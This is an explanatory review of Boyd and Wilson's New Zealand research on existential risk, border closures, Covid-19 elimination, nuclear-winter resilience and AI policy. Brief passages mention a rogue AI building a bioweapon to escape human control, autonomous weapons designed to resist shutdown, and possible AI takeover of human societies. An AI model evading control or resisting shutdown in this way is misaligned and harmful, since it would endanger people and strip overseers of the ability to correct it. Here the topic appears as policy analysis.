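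Few people noticed the work at the time. Boyd told North & South that "twenty people would be overestimating" the audience when they presented it at a conference in Rotorua. New Zealand closed its border to foreign visitors in March 2020. Boyd said he had not foreseen the managed isolation of returning citizens, because the studies assumed that nobody would enter the country.

### Valuing people who do not yet exist

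Both border studies counted only people already alive. *Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2018), published in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly*, extended the calculation to future generations. According to a note on the article, Wilson conceived the idea and analysed the data, while Boyd wrote the manuscript and contributed much of the philosophy.

Boyd and Wilson assumed that New Zealand's population would level off at six million in 2040. If it stayed there for the billion years in which the Earth may remain habitable, about 75 trillion more New Zealanders would live. Their main calculation covered only the next 1,000 years and discounted future life-years by 1% a year, which left 585 million life-years. They also assumed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next year. Multiplying 585 million life-years by $45,000 each and by 0.001 gives $26 billion, the most that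 New Zealand could rationally spend to eliminate that one year's risk. This was a little under a tenth of the country's annual output.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate and on whose lives count. The dollar figures below come from applying the same formula to the article's other life-year totals.

| Whose life-years count, over 1,000 years | Discounted at 1% | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
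| Everyone, including people not yet born | 585 million ($26 billion) | 186 million ($8.4 billion) |
| Only people alive now | 70 million ($3.2 billion) | 53 million ($2.4 billion) |

Without discounting, the total for everyone would be about six billion life-years, and the justified spending would be about $270 billion, or roughly a year's output.

The figures for people alive now look too low. Seventy million life-years among nearly five million people is about 15 each, but the average New Zealander had about 45 years left to live, or about 35 after discounting at 1%. Boyd and Wilson also wrote that the unborn would account for most life-years in ten years' time, but that would require almost half the present population to die within the decade. The totals for everyone do not depend on how life-years are split between the living and the unborn. But the case for protecting people who are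 already alive is at least twice as strong as the article's figures imply, and it requires no view about future generations.

The $26 billion is also an upper limit on what it would be worth spending to eliminate the risk of nuclear war, which no amount of New Zealand money could do. The value of a given measure depends on how far it reduces the risk. One that lowered the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.099% would be worth about $260 million. Boyd and Wilson wrote that decisions should depend on the capacity to reduce a risk and the cost of doing so, but they had no estimates of either. They thought that a 0.1% annual risk might be unrealistically low. It comes to about 10% over a century, and some of the estimates they cited were 25% or even 50%.

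The article sets out four positions on the value of future lives. A society could value all future life-years as much as present ones, or discount them. It could instead care only about people alive now, and either count all their remaining years equally or give more weight to the nearer ones.

Boyd and Wilson gave arguments on both sides. We do not condemn a woman who spends $100,000 on an operation for her sister, although the money could have saved 1,000 starving children. If closeness matters in space and kinship, it might also matter in time. But a policy that will predictably kill people in 300 years seems wrong whoever they turn out to be. They also used the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that much of what people do now would lose its point if humanity were about to end, so the survival of later generations matters to people alive today.

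They also suggested, less convincingly, that a society that discounts the future might have to discount old injustices too, such as breaches of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Māori and the British Crown. A government can owe redress because it broke a promise, whatever weight it gives to lives in other centuries.

They proposed that the government find out what New Zealanders think, through surveys, citizens' juries and hui (Māori assemblies), instead of choosing among the four positions themselves. In the meantime, they suggested a moderate discount rate. They called 3% "probably an unreasonably high discount rate" for this purpose, although Wilson had used it in the border study and in much of his work on tobacco. A 3% rate makes a modest difference within a person's own lifetime, but over a century it reduces a life-year to a twentieth of its value. The Treasury's 6% reduces it to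 about a three-hundredth. A rate chosen for comparing health programmes can therefore determine how much weight future generations get without anyone having debated it.

### Two articles on artificial intelligence

Boyd and Wilson also wrote two articles on AI for *Policy Quarterly*. Boyd is first author of both, and AI seems to have been more his subject than Wilson's. On the Adapt Research blog, Boyd recalled speaking to philosophers in Dunedin in December 2017 about AI as a threat to democracy and free will. He also linked AI to pandemics in a University of Otago press release on the second border study, where he suggested that in future decades a rogue AI might develop a bioweapon to escape human control.

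In the earlier article, Boyd and Wilson (2017), in *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that New Zealand's government was "strikingly upbeat" about AI and had described few of its risks. They discussed four:

- **Bias and injustice.** The government was already using linked personal records to predict who would need social assistance. A system that learns from such data can absorb human prejudice, and officials may be unable to follow its reasoning.
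- **Manipulation of the media.** One security company had estimated that $200,000 would buy enough fake news and fake accounts to start a real demonstration about an invented issue. AI could do this more cheaply and tailor the message to each reader.
- **Economic disruption.** Automation could leave many people without work while a technically skilled minority grew rich.
- **Security and existential risk.** Designers might make autonomous weapons hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them. A highly capable system might also pursue a harmless goal by destructive means.

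They asked the government to fund research on the risks, inform and consult the public, produce clear policy recommendations, press for a global body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and maintain a vision of New Zealand as an equal and free society.

Six years later, *An Artificial Intelligence Agenda for New Zealand* (Mulopulos, 2023) used four of the article's five actions as a checklist. Mulopulos, a former US Senate staffer who had worked on AI legislation, found some progress on research and public information but few specific recommendations, and offered lessons from American policy to help fill the gap. His examples of progress were the work of the industry's AI Forum, a report from the Institute of Directors and a University of Otago project on AI and law. There was less progress than these examples suggested, because Boyd and Wilson had already mentioned all three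 in 2017, when they judged the national response inadequate.

Boyd and Wilson's second article, *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), concentrated on larger dangers. They named six risks that still lacked an adequate policy response: the erosion of democracy, totalitarianism, violent conflict, AI in combination with other threats, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and risks that nobody had yet thought of.

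Several of these involve AI making an older danger worse. AI that analysed satellite images and data from ocean sensors might reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. A country that expects to lose its submarines can no longer count on striking back after an attack, so its rivals may be tempted to strike first. In 2010 trading algorithms wiped 9% off the main US share index in half an hour, and Boyd and Wilson feared a similar chain reaction among autonomous weapons. They also noted that AI that predicts protein shapes could help someone engineer a pandemic.

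Boyd and Wilson proposed a dedicated government unit, with some independence, to study AI alongside other catastrophic risks. Its staff would include technical experts, historians, social scientists and ethicists. They suggested a budget of about 0.01% of GDP, or $25 million in the first year. That is about a thousandth of the $26 billion in their 2018 calculation, and much easier to defend, because it would pay for research into which risks New Zealand could reduce and at what cost.

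One risk they listed was that surveillance could lead a democracy into totalitarianism, but they also suggested that preventing a catastrophe might require intrusive surveillance of military AI and biotechnology. They called this ironic and did not say who would control the surveillance.

In the article's brief discussion of AGI, Boyd and Wilson warned that one state or company could use it to gain an unassailable advantage, or that its goals could be poorly specified or conflict with human wellbeing. They wrote that concerns about AGI were "not particularly pressing now", but cited a survey of experts that put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. They asked policymakers only to agree on when to start thinking about the problem and which signs should make them start sooner.

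That advice was too relaxed even on the evidence they gave. An even chance of AGI within 20 years is far greater than the 0.1% annual risk for which they had thought $26 billion a reasonable price, although the arrival of AGI need not be a catastrophe. In the same article they observed that climate change was still far from solved more than 20 years after the Kyoto Protocol, which is a reason to start early on any problem that needs international agreement. By late 2025, in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) listed failures of advanced AI among the possible triggers of a global collapse and recommended research on safety and "kill switches" for critical systems.

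## Covid-19, nuclear winter and national resilience, 2020 to 2026

On 6 March 2020, a week after New Zealand confirmed its first Covid-19 case, Wilson and his colleagues gave the Ministry of Health two reports, one on options for controlling the border and the other on help New Zealand could offer Pacific islands. The government closed the border to foreign visitors two weeks later. According to the University of Otago's *Contributions to the National Emergency around the COVID-19 Pandemic by BODE3 Staff* (2021), Wilson wrote or co-wrote four more reports for the Ministry that month, advised its epidemiology group and met the Covid-19 minister, Chris Hipkins.

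### How many would die

Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Health Impacts from the COVID-19 Pandemic for New Zealand*, estimated the health toll if the attempt to eliminate the virus failed. In their model, people moved through four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead. The speed of spread depends mainly on the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. They considered 2.5 the most plausible value and also tried 1.5 and 3.5. They assumed that people cut their contacts by 25% for six months or by 50% for nine months.

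In the model, between 8,560 and 14,400 people died with R₀ at 2.5 or 3.5. The lower figure is too low even on the model's own terms, because it comes from a scenario in which the epidemic takes off again after restrictions end and peaks in week 50, but the count stops after a year and misses later deaths. In the worst scenario, Covid-19 patients filled the country's 221 intensive care beds by day 92, and doubling the number of beds delayed this by six days.

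The Ministry's chief science adviser then agreed with Wilson on harsher assumptions for a plausible worst case. Wilson reported the result a day later in *Potential Worse Case Health Impacts from the COVID-19 Pandemic for New Zealand* (2020).

| | Worst scenario, 23 March | Worst case, 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in contacts | 25% for six months | 25% for two months |
| People with symptoms | 3.20 million | 3.32 million |
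| Share of them needing hospital | 1% | 4.4% |
| Share of them dying | 0.45% | 0.83% |
| Deaths | 14,400 | 27,600 |

The number of sick people barely changed, because the virus had already reached nearly everyone in the first version. Deaths almost doubled because Wilson raised the fatality rate. He assumed that 4.4% of sick people would need hospital care, that a quarter of those would need intensive care, and that 75% of the intensive care group would die in overloaded units.

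Wilson told 1News that the worst case had less than a 5% chance (*New modelling shows thousands could die if Covid-19 eradication plan fails*, 2020). RNZ (2020) reported the Otago figures alongside those from another model, in which an unchecked virus infected 89% of the population and killed up to 80,000. That death toll would be about 1.8% of those infected, compared with roughly 0.6% in Wilson's worst case, so the models differed mainly in how deadly the virus was.

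The reports did not cause the lockdown by themselves. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced it on 23 March, the date of the first report, although the Ministry had seen earlier drafts. Officials considered the modelling alongside other information, according to Newstalk ZB's *Covid-19 uncontrolled spread could kill 14,000 in NZ*. The Ministry of Health (2020) said the models described possible futures, not predictions, and would help the government decide when to ease restrictions.

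### The case for elimination

Also on 23 March, Blakely, Baker and Wilson (2020) complained in *The maths and ethics of minimising COVID-19 deaths in NZ* that the government had not made clear whether its strategy was to end transmission or to "flatten the curve" by slowing the spread so that hospitals could cope.

*New Zealand's elimination strategy for the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, justified the first choice. Wilson was a co-author, as was Ayesha Verrall, later the minister behind the smokefree plan. The paper estimated that the virus could infect about 60% of the world's population, using the formula 1 − 1/R₀ with R₀ at 2.5. This estimate was too low because the formula gives the share of people who must be immune before cases start to fall. An unchecked epidemic has so many active cases at that point that it goes on to infect about 89% of people, the figure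 in the rival model.

An elimination strategy keeps a strict lockdown in place until transmission stops, so that people can then live fairly normally behind a controlled border while they wait for a vaccine. Governments that only flatten the curve have to keep reimposing restrictions, because the virus is still circulating when they ease them. In December 2020 Baker, Wilson and Tony Blakely argued in the *BMJ* that elimination could be the best response to other emerging pandemics too. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2020) judged that New Zealand, which had pursued elimination, appeared to have the best health outcome in the OECD up to June, although some other countries had made better use of certain control measures.

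### A comparison of 193 countries

Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), again including Wilson, tested the argument more widely in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*. They compared excess mortality across 193 sovereign jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier trends predicted, adjusted for age, and it includes Covid-19 deaths that a jurisdiction never recorded. They identified Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan as the five jurisdictions with an explicit elimination strategy. They also counted the days each jurisdiction spent at the strictest level of an Oxford index of border controls, which is a ban on arrivals from all regions or a total closure.

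| Group | Number | Excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit elimination strategy | 5 | −2.1 |
| All others | 188 | 166.5 |
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| Non-islands | 145 | 194.3 |
| High-income region | 35 | 27.8 |
| Never at the strictest border level | 33 | 78.8 |
| At that level for less than the median time | 81 | 188.7 |
| At that level for more than the median time | 78 | 167.3 |

The contrast between −2.1 and 166.5 exaggerates what elimination achieved, because the 188 other countries include many poor ones with weak health systems. High-income countries are a fairer comparison for New Zealand, and the gap with them is about 30 deaths per 100,000. In a population of five million, that means 1,500 lives saved rather than 8,400, which is still a large benefit.

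Other researchers had classed Iceland, Japan and South Korea as elimination countries, but Boyd and colleagues left them out and gave reasons. Iceland and Japan also had fewer deaths than expected, so excluding them did not create the result. These two countries show that a rich island could do well without elimination.

The evidence on borders is weaker. Among the 39 islands that reached the strictest level, those that stayed there longer had fewer excess deaths (a correlation of −0.62). But six Pacific states with long closures all have an excess mortality of exactly zero. These are probably modelled values, since real death counts in small populations would vary more, and they strengthen the correlation. Causation may also run the other way, since countries that had kept the virus out had more reason to stay closed than those with large outbreaks. How early a country closed made no detectable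 difference, though Boyd and colleagues counted days from 1 January 2020, not from the country's first case.

Good government is another possible explanation. When the team took account of corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands, the effect of longer closures shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that they could not fully separate the effect of border controls from the quality of the governments running them.

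Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth. In a summary for the Public Health Communication Centre, they wrote of "dramatically superior health outcomes without apparent economic penalties". The study cannot support the claim about economic penalties. It defined growth as the change in a five-year geometric mean of GDP per person. Four of the five years cancel out, so the growth figure for 2019 to 2020 is the average annual growth from 2015 to 2020. A country that grew by 2% a year and then shrank by 8% in 2020 would score about zero. Even on this measure, among the richest third of countries, those with long closures had lower growth (−0.9%) than those with short ones (1.2%), although some of that difference may predate the pandemic.

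Think Global Health's *Does Healthier Mean Wealthier* objects more generally that comparing countries' deaths with their growth cannot settle whether governments face a trade-off, partly because stimulus spending props up growth. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, found that US states with stricter measures did not have significantly better health outcomes, but had higher unemployment, lower GDP and less in-person schooling. This is evidence against long restrictions without elimination, but limited evidence about elimination itself, because American states could not close their borders to one another.

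The best evidence for New Zealand's elimination strategy is that cumulative excess mortality stayed below zero until April 2023, more than a year after the country began reopening its border. Elimination had therefore prevented some deaths rather than just delaying them, because most people had been able to get vaccinated before the country let the virus in.

In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned accepted that elimination had saved many lives but found that the strategy was difficult to exit. Officials should have started work on an alternative much earlier in 2021, and Auckland's lockdown at the end of that year lasted longer than necessary, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). The health minister, Simeon Brown, said New Zealanders were still paying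 for the previous government's choices. The commission found that about half of the $60 billion recovery fund was spent on things unrelated to the pandemic.

Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, with Wilson as last author, responded in *Covid-19 Inquiry* on the day of publication. They welcomed both of the commission's reports and asked for a process to close the border rapidly once a pandemic passes a set threshold of infectivity and severity. They also accepted that only the most severe pandemics might require closure. This is close to the conclusion of the 2017 border model, in which the benefits of closure clearly outweighed the costs only for the deadlier virus.

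### Ranking island refuges

Boyd and Wilson had meanwhile asked which islands might preserve human civilisation through a catastrophe much worse than Covid-19. The people on such a refuge might survive and help the rest of the world recover. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), they used published data to score 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The others were well behind, except possibly Malta and Japan.

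They presented the ranking as a demonstration of a method and left open how much weight each measure should have. They also had no measure of how quickly a country could close its border, which matters most in a pandemic. Covid-19 soon provided a partial test. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and eliminated the virus. Iceland, ranked third, never really closed to European tourists. The countries of Oceania kept the strictest controls for longest, a median of 768 days, but several, such as Tonga and Tuvalu, had too few people to be included in the ranking. It had a population minimum because a refuge needs enough skilled people to rebuild an industrial society as well as to survive.

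An island would need more than distance and border controls to survive a nuclear winter, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate for years. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023), Boyd and Wilson first asked which of 38 island countries could still feed themselves under severe conditions. They then used existing international indices to compare the countries on other factors, such as energy, manufacturing and the effect on the local climate. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appeared most resilient.

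These five would differ in their usefulness as refuges. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could probably grow enough food but have little industry to help other countries rebuild theirs. Australia has huge surpluses of food and energy, but its military ties to the United States make it a likelier target. The indices also reflect peacetime conditions, when countries can import what they lack. Boyd and Wilson examined New Zealand in more detail and found that, without trade, failures in energy supply and a lack of essential manufactured parts could cause rapid social breakdown despite plentiful food.

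### Crops for a nuclear winter and fuel for tractors

Two later studies quantified that weakness. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) used linear programming, the method Wilson had used to design bread, to find the frost-resistant crops that would give everyone in New Zealand enough energy and protein from the least land. The best combination was wheat and carrots. The solutions contain only one or two crops because there were only two nutritional requirements, and the solution to a linear programme rarely includes more ingredients than there are constraints. Such a diet would not keep people healthy for long, so the result is more useful as a guide to which crops use land efficiently.

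The more important result is that the country does not grow enough of these crops to feed its population without trade. If war stopped trade but did not change the climate, current production would fall 26% short. In the worst scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, yields would drop by 61%, cutting production from 74% of what people need to 29%.

The calculation leaves out meat and milk, which New Zealand exports in large quantities and produces from grass that tolerates frost, so it does not mean that most New Zealanders would starve. In a companion paper in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*, Wilson, Prickett and Boyd concluded that the country could potentially feed itself in a nuclear winter. But farms would need fuel for their machinery, and New Zealand imports all its refined fuel.

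In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues, with Wilson as last author, estimated the minimum diesel New Zealand would need to feed its population if fuel imports stopped. Stored diesel would last weeks with ordinary use and months with strict rationing. In a normal climate, growing enough wheat to feed everyone would take as little as 5.4 million litres a year. Potatoes would take 12.3 million and dairy farming 38.7 million. A nuclear winter would raise all three figures because farmers would have to work more land to produce the same amount of food.

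The wheat would occupy 24% of the land now used for grain, and canola for the tractors' biodiesel would occupy another 1% to 7%. The team suggested building refineries for canola fuel and growing more canola before any catastrophe.

The wheat figure is surprisingly small, at about a litre of diesel per person per year. At $2 a litre, a year's supply would cost about $11 million, so a reserve for farms could be a cheap first step while the country decides about refineries. However, diesel deteriorates in storage, and farms also need spare parts, fertiliser and someone to transport the harvest. New Zealand kept trading during the fuel crisis of 2026, so the crisis did not test the study's central scenario, which would require imports to stop for longer than the stocks last.

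Boyd, Wilson and others also interviewed experts about the effects of a northern hemisphere nuclear war for the wider Aotearoa New Zealand Catastrophe Resilience Project, according to Adapt Research's blog. The project's main finding concerned the same weakness. Boyd and Wilson wrote in 2025 that the greatest danger to New Zealand is a long breakdown in trade that cuts off fuel and other industrial supplies.

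### A national body for catastrophic risk

Since 2021 Boyd and Wilson have argued that ordinary departments will not prepare for such events, because ministers face an election every three years. In their November 2025 article they called for independent institutions protected from that pressure, and offered two main options, a chief risk officer or a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. They also recommended the "three lines of defence" that companies use, in which managers handle the risks in their own area, a specialist team sets standards and checks the managers' work, and independent auditors check both. In government, a chief risk officer would fit the second role, and a commissioner who answers to Parliament instead of ministers would fit the third.

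Besides planning, Boyd and Wilson wanted a law that defines basic needs, such as water, food and communications, and obliges the government to supply them throughout a catastrophe. They suggested borrowing to pay for preparations, so that future beneficiaries share the cost. They also suggested raising money from taxes on tobacco, alcohol, gambling and junk food, though tobacco tax revenue would fall if Wilson's other policies reduced smoking.

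Politicians have shown limited interest. Before the 2023 election the Public Health Communication Centre questioned the five parties in Parliament about long-term risks, including nuclear war and out-of-control AI. Wilson said their answers showed inadequate concern, according to Scoop's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*

The public seems more willing. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, summarised a survey of 1,012 adults that they had carried out in 2024 and published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They used ChatGPT to condense their journal article for the summary, then checked and developed the text themselves. The survey asked two main questions:

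- Should the government develop specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic? 66% were in favour.
- Should it set up a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on these risks? 60% were in favour.

Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support. Political orientation made no major difference, which is unusual for a public health question in New Zealand and could help an institution survive a change of government.

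People can support a plan in a survey without having to pay for it, though, and they might answer differently if the money had to come from hospitals. Kerr and his co-authors suggested citizens' assemblies to find out how people weigh such choices. Wilson was less cautious in a University of Otago press release, where he said the survey clearly showed that most people want the government to plan for such disasters while there is still time. He proposed an agency that New Zealand could run alone or with Australia.

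### The 2025 hazards briefing and AI

In August 2025 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, praised its emphasis on prevention but identified four gaps: AI, nuclear war, volcanic winters and extreme pandemics. The draft did not mention nuclear war. It discussed AI as a tool for managing risk, but they wrote that the draft "fails to adequately address the dark side of this emerging technology".

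They named robot armies, cyber-attacks and interference with the control of nuclear weapons as hazards. They added that the risks "could plausibly even involve eventual AI-takeover of human societies", perhaps through several engineered pandemics released at once. They asked the government to work with similar countries on treaties to govern AI, and to protect New Zealand against cyber-attacks and AI-generated misinformation.

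They justified including AI in the briefing by writing that some expert groups consider an AI catastrophe more likely than other major types. Their source was a forecasting tournament whose participants disagreed on this point. Specialists put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, compared with 8% for nuclear war. Forecasters chosen for their past accuracy gave 2% for AI and 4% for nuclear war. Both groups' estimates are high enough to justify including both dangers in a national briefing.

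AI is less prominent in the longer critique that Boyd and Wilson published that November. In the abstract, they asked the government to add nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics to its list of hazards, but not AI. In the article, they treated the spread of AI mainly as one of 14 pressures that make the world more fragile. They feared sudden failures in connected power, transport and financial systems, and a loss of people's capacity to make decisions. Their remedies included building systems in separate modules, so that one failure does not spread to the rest, and using AI itself to look for solutions.

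The department continued to gather public opinion on significant national risks, and published Ipsos' *2026 National Risks Public Survey* in August 2026. The government has not created the independent commission that Wilson and his colleagues proposed.

Wilson's most specific statements on AI date from 2025. The 193-country study, published that October, warned that AI could make it easier to engineer a pathogen. In their March 2026 response to the Covid-19 inquiry, he and Baker again gave engineered pathogens as a reason to prepare quickly, but their main argument did not mention AI.
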